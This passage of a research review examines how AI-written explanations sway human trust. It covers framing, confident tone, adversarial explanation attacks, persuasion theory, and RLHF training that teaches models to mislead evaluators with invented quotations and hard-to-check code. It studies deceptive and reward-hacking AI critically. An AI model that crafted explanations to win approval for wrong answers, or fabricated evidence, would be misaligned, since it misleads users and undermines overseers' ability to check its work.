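The paragraph about burning pain and antacids does little to make the diagnosis easier to check for the physician reading about the patient with chest pain. It supports reflux, but a heart problem could cause the same symptoms. A note that also listed angina as a possibility and recorded that nobody had done an ECG would show the physician which test could confirm the diagnosis, though the note alone would not confirm it.

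### The same information in different words

A reader can also make a worse decision because of how an explanation is worded, even when its facts are right. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, call this rhetorical misalignment and measure it as a loss of payoff:

loss = R\*(ℓ) − R(ℓ)

Here ℓ is the wording in which the AI presents its information. R\*(ℓ), which is much like the rational benchmark of Guo and colleagues, is the expected payoff of an ideal reasoner who reads that wording. R(ℓ) is the expected payoff of an actual person who reads it.

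Cheng and colleagues give the example of a physician who reads either that 70% of patients improve with a treatment or that 30% have adverse effects. These statements give different information, because a patient who fails to improve may have no adverse effects, but the paper treats them as two descriptions of the same data. A fair comparison would be between "70% improve" and "30% do not improve". This kind of misalignment is difficult to study because it is easy to change the information by accident while trying to change only the wording.

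The definition would also count it as a loss from the wording if a person fell short of the ideal reasoner because they knew too little medicine. To attribute a loss to the wording, a researcher has to hold the information fixed and compare different ways of presenting it.

In a simulation by Cheng and colleagues, eight language models presented the same pool of medical claims to two readers, both played by another model, DeepSeek-V3.1. One reader was instructed to reason like a statistician, and the other to show human biases, such as giving too much weight to the first thing it read. When the five more capable models wrote the text, the two readers' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. With the three smallest models, the biased reader was about 3 to 6 points less accurate. This suggests that wording matters more in the output of small models, but a language model instructed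 to be biased may not behave much like a physician.

### Confident tone and one-sided arguments

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of tone on 800 people. Each participant read an AI's moral judgment and step-by-step reasoning about a situation shown in a picture and described in a short text. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They also used words such as "perhaps" or "definitely" to make the tone hedged, neutral or confident.

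The participants then had to say whether the reasoning contained an error. They reported one in 50.4% of cases when the tone was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Their agreement with the judgment and their trust in the system hardly changed.

Readers reported errors less often when an explanation sounded confident, and Park and colleagues conclude that confidence makes people worse at noticing errors. But part of the drop could be a fall in false alarms. Readers reported errors in about 58% of the flawed explanations, while the percentages for the three tones average only 46%. The lower figure makes sense only if it also includes the sound explanations, where readers wrongly reported errors 15.5% of the time. The drop may therefore not mean that readers were less able to tell good reasoning from bad.

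The kind of error mattered more than the tone. Readers noticed 69.0% of the contradictions and 66.3% of the invented details, but only 39.4% of the missing steps. Missing steps were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in unaltered reasoning from six models. The readers had to answer a direct question about errors, but nobody prompts a busy physician to ask what a note has left out, such as the missing ECG.

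Explanations can even affect people's judgment of everyday matters they know well. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, used common-sense questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. For each question, they chose a right answer and a wrong one, and had GPT-4o write arguments for and against each. The argument for "bedroom" was that bedrooms are quiet and private, and the argument against it was that many people share theirs. People then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 to 5.

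An argument for a wrong answer raised its rating by nearly half a point, but an argument for a right answer lowered its rating, by 0.26 points in one set of questions and 0.44 in the other. Palta and colleagues suggest that people don't expect anyone to argue for the obvious, so a defence of the right answer makes them wonder whether the answer is in doubt.

Together, these shifts narrowed the gap between the average ratings of right and wrong answers from 1.76 to 1.03 points in one set of questions and from 1.94 to 1.05 in the other. The ratings without arguments came from different people in an earlier study, so differences between the groups may explain some of the change. The usual design of AI assistants creates much the same situation, since an assistant asked to explain itself normally argues for whatever answer it has just given.

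### When people with medical training get wrong advice

Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment with 162 people who reported having medical training or clinical experience. The participants answered questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, read an analysis by one of eight language models, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. The low starting score suggests that many of them weren't practising physicians.

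Participants changed a right answer to a wrong one in an average of 2.81% of cases across the eight models. The rate was zero with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.6% with a small open model that was right only half the time.

Cheng and colleagues link these harmful changes to the models' wording. In one case, a participant correctly answered a question about a patient with earwax who reported hearing well, then switched to a wrong answer after seeing a model's analysis that mentioned possible undiagnosed hearing loss. Cheng and colleagues see this as an exaggerated fear of a bad outcome. But the analysis included a new claim about the patient, which could have changed the participant's mind however it was worded.

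Some of the harmful changes might have happened without any AI. People who answer an exam question twice sometimes talk themselves out of the right answer, and the experiment had no group that answered twice without reading an analysis. The closest thing to a control is the set of cases where the model was right:

| | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who began with the right answer and abandoned it | 5.6% | 10.3% |
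| Participants who began with a wrong answer and corrected it | 36.4% | 17.4% |

People were nearly twice as likely to abandon a right answer when the model was wrong as when it was right. Still, the published rates imply that in about half of the roughly 30 harmful changes, people dropped a correct answer that the model had also given. They may have misread the analysis, been distracted by a detail in it, or just had second thoughts.

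If ordinary second thoughts account for the 5.6%, wrong advice made people about 5 percentage points more likely to abandon a right answer. With so few cases, the true increase could be anywhere from about zero to ten points. But people are probably less likely to change an answer when a model agrees with it, so the rate without AI might be higher than 5.6%, and the effect of wrong advice would then be even smaller.

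The same uncertainty affects the benefits. Participants corrected 17.4% of their wrong answers after reading an analysis that also reached a wrong answer. Some may have found a useful fact in the analysis, while others may have benefited from a second look at the question. A control group would probably have improved somewhat too, so we can't credit the models with the full rise from 45.7% to 57.5%.

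Participants lost more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. When they started with a wrong answer and the model gave the right one, they failed to switch almost two thirds of the time. The models were right in 65.0% of cases, so a participant who accepted every model answer would have beaten the average final score. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments where the AI was better than the people.

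The result could also be different in a consultation, because an exam question contains all the information needed to answer it and a mistake harms nobody. A physician in practice can order a test when in doubt, but may also have a full waiting room and no second chance to answer.

### How often users question an answer

In experiments, people know that researchers are studying their decisions. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) instead studied ordinary use, in conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to release for research. They found 368,644 exchanges in which an AI system made a claim or recommendation that could be checked and the user's next message engaged with it. In 28.7% of these, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on without visible doubt.

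This figure could overestimate or underestimate how often people check. Many people look things up elsewhere, which doesn't show up in the conversation. But Biswas and Lin could count an answer only if the user sent another message, so they left out the last answer in each conversation, which may often be the one the user acts on. A language model also classified the messages. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the checks and challenges it identified in a sample, but the researchers didn't measure how many it had missed.

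Conversations varied widely around this average. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five such exchanges, people questioned or objected to at least 70% of the AI's answers. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing. The records don't show which answers were wrong, so it isn't known whether those were the ones people questioned.

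Users who did want to check an answer often had little to check it against. Biswas and Lin's software found references to research, reports, experts or other outside authorities in 31.9% of the answers, but a link or other source the user could open in only 1.46%. The first figure is probably too high, because a small audit found that only about two thirds of the detected references were genuine. The second may be too low, because some sources may have appeared on the screen without being saved in the records. Even after correction for false matches, answers that appealed to an authority were about 16 times as common as answers that included a web address. A user who doubted such a claim usually had to search for the source or ask the same model about it.

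## What happens when explanations are written to defend wrong answers

An explanation usually defends a wrong answer unintentionally, because the system made a mistake and then produced an argument for it. Fan and colleagues describe adversarial explanation attacks, in which someone deliberately changes the argument but leaves the case and the answer the same. For the chest-pain patient, the attack succeeds if a reworded note keeps the physician trusting a wrong diagnosis of reflux.

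Their examples of how an attacker could get at the explanations, in a clinical tool and a financial assistant, are hypothetical. They report no case of anyone doing this to a working product.

False explanations from AI systems do reach the public in other ways. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) describes AI-generated videos, some of them aimed at children, that give false scientific explanations, such as that the ancient Egyptians used pyramids to generate electricity. These videos often get millions of views. But their makers publish them openly as their own work, which is different from secretly rewriting what a hospital's or bank's assistant tells its users. The experiments can show whether such tampering would work, but not how often it happens.

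### An early experiment with law students

Before language models were writing explanations, researchers had shown that explanations could mislead people in this way. Lakkaraju and Bastani (*How do I fool you?*, 2019) asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted it to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and to ignore race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the jail terms and missed court dates.

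They also generated three explanations of this model, each a list of if-then rules. All three lists had high fidelity, meaning that they gave the same prediction as the model in at least 97% of new cases. Even a list that matches every prediction can be wrong about which facts the model uses. For example, a list can have high fidelity without mentioning race, because other facts in the records can stand in for it, as postcode can for ethnicity.

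Forty-one of the students saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Second explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
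| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 88% |

With only about ten students in each group, these percentages are rough (9.1% is probably one student out of 11), but the jump from about 10% to 70% or more is far too large to be chance. Leaving out race and gender accounted for nearly all of the increase, and adding the facts that students wanted to see persuaded perhaps two more of them.

Everyone in this experiment judged the same model, so the differences must come from what they read about it. But Lakkaraju and Bastani asked about the model as a whole, and a student willing to deploy it might still overrule it in a particular case. The deception also mostly failed when six other students could ask for different explanations of the same model, including how it treated people of different races. Only one of them trusted it.

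### Forty questions, thirty wrong answers

Fan and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, and had the language model Llama 3.3 70B write a short explanation for one of the options, sometimes the right one and sometimes a wrong one. They told the model to persuade the reader and to assume that the option was correct without checking. They then discarded the explanations that another model rated as least convincing, along with any that contained obvious fabrications.

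The explanations varied in four ways:

- seven modes of reasoning, such as an analogy, a series of steps or a plain statement
- three types of evidence: citations and statistics, an equation or proof, or neither
- three styles of communication: neutral, flattering or sympathetic
- two formats: plain prose, or text with visual emphasis such as bullet points and emoji

This gives 126 combinations. The 205 participants came from a US university and from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each saw 40 questions in random order, 30 of them with a wrong answer, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. They also gave the main reason for each rating: the explanation, their own confidence in the answer, their attitude to AI, or something else. The survey warned people who left the page, which made it difficult to look things up.

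One sample question is what keeps food out of the larynx during swallowing. The AI answers that the epiglottis moves upward. In its explanation, it compares the epiglottis to a smart lid that covers the airway, cites a well-known physiology textbook and compliments the reader's intuition. The epiglottis actually folds down, as a lid would have to, so a careful reader could use the explanation to find the mistake.

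To measure the effect of an attack, Fan and colleagues define the trust miscalibration gap:

ΔT(q, s) = E[T(u, q, e_A(q, s))] − E[T(u, q, e_B(q))]

Here T is the trust rating that participant u gives on question q, and E is the average over participants. The attacker's explanation, e_A, uses the framing s, and e_B is a benign explanation. A gap far below zero means people trust the attacker's explanation much less than the benign one. A gap of zero means the attack doesn't reduce trust, and a positive gap means people trust the attacker's explanation more.

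In about 65% of trials, participants said the explanation was the main reason for their rating. In these trials, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.25). When participants said they relied on their own knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Fan and colleagues conclude that people who rely on a persuasive explanation can't detect that the answer is wrong.

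The results also differed greatly by difficulty and subject. The table includes all trials, whatever reason people gave. The ratings of right answers to medium and hard questions are calculated from the published regression.

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
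| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |

People trusted wrong answers more than right ones on hard questions, and also in medicine and business. Fan and colleagues suggest that people defer to the explanation when they can't easily check the answer, and that an authoritative tone is more persuasive in subjects that depend on facts.

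### Was it the explanation or the answer?

The experiment compared right answers with wrong ones, and every answer came with an argument in its favour, so it can't show how much of this trust came from the explanations.

This matters most for the reversals. Exam writers choose wrong options that will tempt candidates. Many adults remember from school that the epiglottis has something to do with swallowing, and might have picked that option without any explanation. The right answer to a hard question can look odd by comparison. Participants could therefore have trusted wrong answers more than right ones even if they had ignored every explanation.

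The two figures, 4.53 and 4.59, are also close partly because of how the researchers selected the trials. Suppose 100 people see a wrong answer and 20 of them know it is wrong. Those 20 will probably say they relied on their own knowledge, which leaves 80 who couldn't tell. If the researchers then look only at people who relied on the explanation, right and wrong answers will get similar ratings. But the explanation may not be the cause, since this group excludes most of the people who could tell the difference.

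Across all trials, people rated wrong answers 0.37 points lower than right ones. The ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so this is a small difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. It is close to the d′ of 0.16 for people who saw no explanation in the study by Palod and colleagues. The comparison is loose because the questions and participants were different, but it suggests that people with no explanation might have done just as badly on these exam questions.

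The experiment also measures a different gap from the one in the formula. The formula compares an explanation framed by an attacker with a benign explanation that has no special framing. This would isolate the effect of the framing if both explanations defended the same wrong answer. But in the experiment, explanations for right and wrong answers came from the same template, with the same range of styles and the same instruction to persuade. An explanation counted as "adversarial" only because its answer was wrong. An ordinary assistant justifying its own mistake would produce much the same text, so the results apply as much to accidental errors as to deliberate attacks.

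Marusich and colleagues came closer to the comparison in the formula because they varied the style of the explanations while keeping the predictions the same. Persuasive wording didn't raise reliance more than neutral wording, but it may still have done some harm, because fewer of the participants who read it were more accurate than the AI.

Fan and colleagues also didn't record whether anyone accepted an answer. They define T as willingness to rely on the answer, but the sample screen asks how much the participant trusts the explanation. Someone could trust an explanation that cites a real textbook and still choose another option. The study therefore has no data on the person's decision, y_h, where the line in their model ends.

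The paper describes its estimates as a lower bound because real products add time pressure and richer displays. That doesn't follow, because a physician in practice can also look something up, ask a colleague or order an ECG, and the participants could do none of these.

### Framing, age and education

The software assigned framings at random, so comparisons between framings are more reliable than the comparison between right and wrong answers. In nearly every subject, people trusted explanations with citations and statistics more than those without. A neutral tone usually did better than flattery or sympathy. Fan and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations are most convincing when they resemble the way experts communicate.

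The paper's ranking of particular combinations is much less reliable. Equations or proofs appear in all ten of the least trusted combinations and in five of the ten most trusted. According to the paper, only explanations for mathematics and logic questions could use them. That subject had 826 trials with wrong answers, and 42 combinations included an equation or proof, so each combination had at most about 20 trials on average. Averages from so few ratings vary a lot by chance, which probably explains why these combinations appear at both ends of the list.

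Fan and colleagues also describe people with less education as more vulnerable, but participants who had finished only high school rated wrong answers about the same as those with a master's degree, averaging 4.37 and 4.38. The master's group rated right answers higher, at 4.97 compared with 4.63, so they were somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones but no more suspicious of the wrong ones.

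The paper applies a different standard to people who strongly trusted AI before the study. They rated wrong answers at 4.61 and right ones at 5.78, the largest difference of any group by initial trust, so they would be the least vulnerable by the measure the paper uses for education. The paper calls them vulnerable because their ratings were high overall. This confuses acceptance bias, the tendency to rate any answer highly, with discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A hospital choosing whom to train would need to know which of the two it was trying to change.

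Age shows a clearer pattern. The gap was 0.14 points among people aged 18 to 24 and between about 0.5 and 0.6 points in the age groups from 25 to 64. It was 1.07 points among people aged 65 or older, but that group had only five people.

Trust fell slightly during the survey, by 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 points over all 40. Fan and colleagues also report that it fell to nearly 2.0 after someone had detected ten attacks in a row, but they counted a low rating of a wrong answer as a detection. Anyone who gives ten low ratings in a row is probably a sceptical person who will give another, so the drop can't show that detecting attacks made people more sceptical.

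### A wrong verdict with and without reasons

Danry and colleagues had already run an experiment with the missing comparison. Their preprint, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), reports 23,840 ratings from 1,192 people. About half judged news headlines and the rest judged trivia. They rated each statement from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict, and could then revise their rating.

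Some people saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a sentence or two of reasons. Each of the four groups had about 300 people, and roughly half the verdicts were wrong. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, wrote the reasons by completing "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". For example, to argue that a true headline about President Biden visiting American troops in Poland was false, it wrote that he had only visited troops in Germany.

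These are the average final ratings for headlines, calculated from the regression in the published version:

| What people saw | True headlines | False headlines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 3.62 | 1.68 | 1.94 |
| Right verdict with reasons | 3.77 | 1.61 | 2.16 |
| Wrong verdict | 2.61 | 2.39 | 0.22 |
| Wrong verdict with reasons | 2.36 | 2.64 | −0.28 |

Most of the effect came from the wrong verdict alone, which cut the gap in belief between true and false headlines from 1.94 points to 0.22. Adding reasons lowered belief in true headlines by another quarter of a point and raised belief in false ones by the same amount, so people believed false headlines more than true ones.

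The paper describes the effect of reasons on true headlines with a coefficient of −0.72, which looks far larger than a quarter of a point because it measures the gap between two effects. Reasons widened the difference between true and false headlines by 0.22 points when the verdict was right and narrowed it by 0.50 points when the verdict was wrong.

The same numbers show when explanations of this kind would help overall. If a share p of the verdicts is wrong, reasons change the average difference by

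0.22 · (1 − p) − 0.50 · p = 0.22 − 0.72p

This is positive as long as fewer than about 31% of the verdicts are wrong, assuming people react the same way whatever the error rate. A fact-checking service that was right nine times out of ten would then do better, on average, to give its reasons. That average benefit would matter little if an attacker chose which headlines the service got wrong.

Danry and colleagues also found deceptive explanations more persuasive than honest ones. With false headlines, for example, deceptive explanations changed people's ratings by an average of 0.68 points and honest ones by 0.39. The researchers suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional, as false news often is. A simpler possibility is that people who start out mostly right have more room to move in the wrong direction. Someone who already rates a false headline at 1.5 can lower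 the rating by only half a point after an honest explanation, but could raise it by 3.5 points after a deceptive one.

### Why trivia gave a different result

With trivia, adding reasons to a wrong verdict made no significant difference. People told that a false statement was true rated it 3.48 without reasons and 3.47 with them, so the verdict alone had already convinced them. Danry and colleagues suggest that people need less persuading about trivia because they care less about it. Participants also said they knew less about the false trivia than about the false headlines.

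This matters for the MMLU experiment because exam questions, such as one about the epiglottis, are more like trivia than news. If people accept an answer when they have no opinion of their own, Fan and colleagues might have found nearly as much trust in wrong answers without any explanations.

The trivia result has its own weaknesses. The paper labels as true the statement that the black box in a plane is black. The "honest" explanation says the box has a coat of matte black paint, and the "deceptive" one says it is bright orange. Flight recorders are bright orange, so anyone who believed the deceptive explanation was right. One wrong label among 28 statements would not hide a real effect, but a few more could.

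### Logic, reflection and knowledge

An explanation is logically valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its reasons are true. Danry and colleagues found that invalid explanations were less effective than valid ones at making people believe false headlines (p = 0.02), but validity made no significant difference when the AI argued against true headlines. They recommend teaching people to recognise faulty logic.

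The result for false headlines probably has more to do with the headlines than with logic. Only a few of them came with a valid argument. One was that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and delete it, and another was that Michelle Obama thought she and her husband deserved seats on the Supreme Court. The headlines with invalid arguments included one about Dick Cheney being hanged at Guantánamo Bay, which is harder to believe regardless of the argument.

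Some of the valid arguments were valid only because the reason restated the conclusion. For example, the reason given for believing that Musk had offered to buy Facebook was, in essence, that he had. A physician who checked only the logic of a note could accept such an argument for reflux without checking whether the reasons are true, which is what matters.

Participants also took a test of cognitive reflection, the habit of questioning the first answer that comes to mind. In earlier research, people who scored well on such tests were better at spotting false news. In this study, high scores gave no detectable protection against wrong verdicts, whether or not the verdicts came with reasons. The test had only three questions, so the study could have missed a modest protective effect.

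People who trusted AI more were more easily misled by wrong verdicts given without an explanation, but adding an explanation didn't significantly increase this effect. People who said they knew more about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suspect overconfidence, but people rated their knowledge after judging the headline, so the explanation itself may have made some of them feel well informed.

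### A newer model that argues back

GPT-3 is far weaker than current models. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with more recent models, which recorded whether people changed their answers. In the first, 123 undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability and similar subjects. They then discussed five of them with an "advisor", OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to say false things.

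In the first four conversations, the advisor defended the right answer every time for some students, half the time for others and never for the rest. After each conversation, students answered again and learned the right answer. In the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the student.

When an advisor with a perfect record argued for a wrong answer, 23 of 24 students adopted it. An advisor that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of students in the fifth conversation, where it was sometimes right. The researchers chose the fifth question from those each student was least confident about, and they estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. The conversations also raised students' average confidence on the fifth question from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

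The students whose advisor had a perfect record were in much the same position as an attacker's likely victims. An attacker who rewrites the note for one patient in a thousand leaves the system's good record intact, so physicians will have good reason to believe the note. By contrast, three quarters of the answers in the MMLU experiment were wrong, as were half the verdicts on headlines.

Jones and colleagues report that people learned to distrust a bad advisor only if they found out the right answers. With this feedback, people followed helpful advisors 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without it, they followed consistently wrong advisors 48% of the time and consistently right ones 38%. A physician who reviews notes after a chat may learn weeks later that a patient had a heart attack, or may never find out.

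Another experiment compared conversations with a one-line statement of the advisor's answer. Conversations were substantially more persuasive, which suggests that arguments from a newer model also add persuasive force to a bare answer. But in a conversation, unlike in a written note, the advisor can respond to each doubt as it comes up. The attacker here also has more power than in Fan and colleagues' threat model, because it chooses the answer as well as the argument.

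Across the experiments, true answers had an advantage over false ones only when people were already very confident in their own answer. This fits the MMLU results, in which people marked down wrong answers when the questions were easy or when they relied on their own knowledge. This does protect people, but the protection is weakest where they most need an AI's advice.

It is harder to say whether this would protect professionals. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested law students, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that experts could respond differently from their participants. In the medical exam experiment by Cheng and colleagues, few people with medical training abandoned a right answer because of wrong advice, but nobody had written that advice to mislead them.

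The undergraduates did notice when their advisor was unreliable. When asked how often it had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the consistently wrong advisor 5.6 and the consistently right one 3.0. But they couldn't tell why it was wrong, and rated honest error (5.7) and deliberate deception (5.9) almost equally likely. A physician who caught several bad notes in a row would probably report a faulty model, and the hospital might then spend weeks testing the diagnoses while someone kept rewriting the reasons.

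## What happens when the explainer is rewarded for being believed

Explanations can become misleading without anyone tampering with them. Suppose the company that supplies the diagnostic system counts how many diagnoses physicians sign, and adjusts the system to raise that number. Nobody at the company wants to send a heart patient home with antacids. But a note that gets a diagnosis signed raises the count whether the diagnosis is right or wrong, and the company may never learn which it was.

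Economists studied this problem long before language models existed. In their theories, a sender knows something, a receiver has to act on it, and the two want different things. The theories differ mainly in whether the sender can make a binding promise about what to reveal.

### Cheap talk

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who cannot commit to honesty. Economists call this cheap talk when messages are also free to send and the receiver can't verify them. Suppose an adviser knows what a used car is worth, on a scale from 0 to 1, and would like the buyer to overestimate it by 0.12. If the adviser always added 0.12, a sensible buyer would subtract it. The adviser would then add more and the buyer would subtract more, so the buyer can't believe any exact figure.

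The buyer can believe a vaguer claim. If all values are equally common, the adviser can credibly reveal only whether the car is worth more or less than 0.26. The buyer then estimates 0.63 or 0.13, the middle of each range. For a car worth exactly 0.26, the adviser would like an estimate of 0.38, which is equally far from both. The adviser prefers the low estimate for any cheaper car and the high estimate for any more expensive one, so the adviser has no reason to lie. Sobel and Crawford proved that in any stable communication of this kind, the sender reveals only the range that contains the truth. More ranges are possible when the two sides' interests are closer. If the adviser wanted an overestimate of only 0.01, there could be seven.

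A sender who wants every answer accepted, right or wrong, can't achieve even this much. Suppose 40 out of 100 answers are right, and the reader accepts an answer only if it has at least an even chance of being right. If one style of explanation persuaded the reader, the sender would use it for every answer. The style would then reveal nothing, and each answer would still have a 40% chance of being right, so the reader would reject them all, including the 40 right ones. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) notes that cheap talk always has a stable outcome in which the sender reveals nothing, and in this example no other outcome is stable.

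### Committing to a rule in advance

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the sender picks a rule for what to reveal before learning the facts, tells the receiver the rule and can't depart from it. The paper's example is a prosecutor who chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, and must report the results. In the example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The investigation that produces the most convictions incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

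The same method works on the 100 answers. If the sender gives convincing explanations for all 40 right answers and for a share s of the 60 wrong ones, the chance that a convincingly explained answer is right is

40 / (40 + 60s)

This is at least one half as long as s is no more than two thirds. The table shows what different rules achieve when accepting a right answer gains the reader 1 point and accepting a wrong one loses 1 point:

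| Answers with a convincing explanation | Accepted | Accepted and wrong | Reader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The 40 right answers | 40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| The 40 right answers and 40 of the wrong ones | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| All 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the third rule, the reader accepts 80 answers, half of them wrong, without making any error of reasoning. (The reader is exactly undecided about each of the 80, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an undecided receiver does what the sender prefers. Without that assumption, the sender can defend 39 wrong answers instead of 40.) The explanations carry information, since the 20 answers without a convincing explanation are certainly wrong. But they don't benefit the reader, who would do just as well by rejecting every answer.

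If a share μ of the answers is right and the reader needs a probability of at least t to accept, the sender can get a share μ/t accepted. If accepting a wrong answer loses the reader 5 points instead of 1, t rises to five sixths, and the sender can get only 48 answers accepted, 8 of them wrong. Robertson finds that a prosecutor still benefits from persuasion when the judge is extremely averse to a wrongful conviction, as long as the prosecutor doesn't underestimate that aversion. A sender who thought this reader needed only an even chance, and so defended 40 wrong answers along with the 40 right ones, would get no answers accepted.

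When a sender wants its answers accepted, it has less reason to be informative as those answers become more accurate. If 80 of the 100 answers are right and the reader accepts any answer with at least an even chance of being right, the reader will accept all 100 without an explanation. The sender then gains nothing by pointing out the 20 wrong ones.

### Readers who reason badly, and readers who can check

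Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other form of communication can get the sender more than this, but their proof assumes that the receiver understands how the sender behaves. If a reader instead takes every convincing explanation at face value, the sender can defend all 100 answers, and the reader will accept them all and lose an average of 0.20 points per answer. Readers who never learn the right answers, like some of the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, have little chance of working out the sender's rule.

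A sender can cancel the benefit of a reader's checks by defending more wrong answers. Suppose the reader has a test that catches a third of wrong answers and never rejects a right one. If the sender keeps defending 40 wrong answers, the test catches about 13 of them and the reader benefits. But a sender who knows about the test can defend all 60 wrong answers. The test then catches 20, so the reader accepts 40 right answers and 40 wrong ones, the same as without the test. The reader benefits only if the test catches more than a third of wrong answers. A test that catches half leaves 30 wrong answers among 70 accepted ones, for an average payoff of 0.10.

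Kolotilin (2011) studied receivers who have private information and found that better-informed receivers can be easier for a sender to influence, and that more precise information can leave a receiver worse off.

### How training can reward persuasion

A language model can end up following something like this rule without anyone having worked it out. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people approve some of a model's outputs or say which ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these judgments. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

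Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training raises the score, and developers hope that correctness will rise with it. But the language model can also score higher by making its wrong answers look right, which researchers call reward hacking. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives a simple example. People can tell whether an answer's citations support it only by checking them, a laborious step that is left out when preferences are collected.

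### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens with small models that are now several generations old. In the first task, Llama 2 7B answered two-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answers. In the second, Deepseek-Coder 7B wrote programs to solve benchmark problems that had an average of 34 automatic tests each.

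They used two reward models for the reading questions. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the general one on users' preferences between chatbot answers on a public website. For the programs, the reward depended only on whether the code passed the two easiest tests. This was a reasonable imitation of how people check programs, since those in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests on average.

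People then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which. For the reading questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

Correctness barely changed with training, but approval rose:

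| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the two percentages refer to the same questions. With the task-specific reward, readers were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

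If correctness had stayed exactly the same, these figures would also show where the extra approvals went, because approving one more wrong output adds an error and approving one more right output removes one. For programs, approvals and errors rose by almost the same amount, so virtually all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward, people approved about 11 more wrong answers per 100 outputs and about 5 fewer right ones. With the general reward, they approved about 8 more wrong answers and 1 more right one. The training therefore made people worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, as well as more inclined to accept outputs in general.

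The evaluators were diligent. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions, and with the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the model was trained than before. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, it argued consistently, and any evidence it invented was more convincing. In one case it made up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Its programs also became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One wrong program from the trained model passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program it wrote for the same problem before training passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

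Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on these models.

### What the reward models could not see

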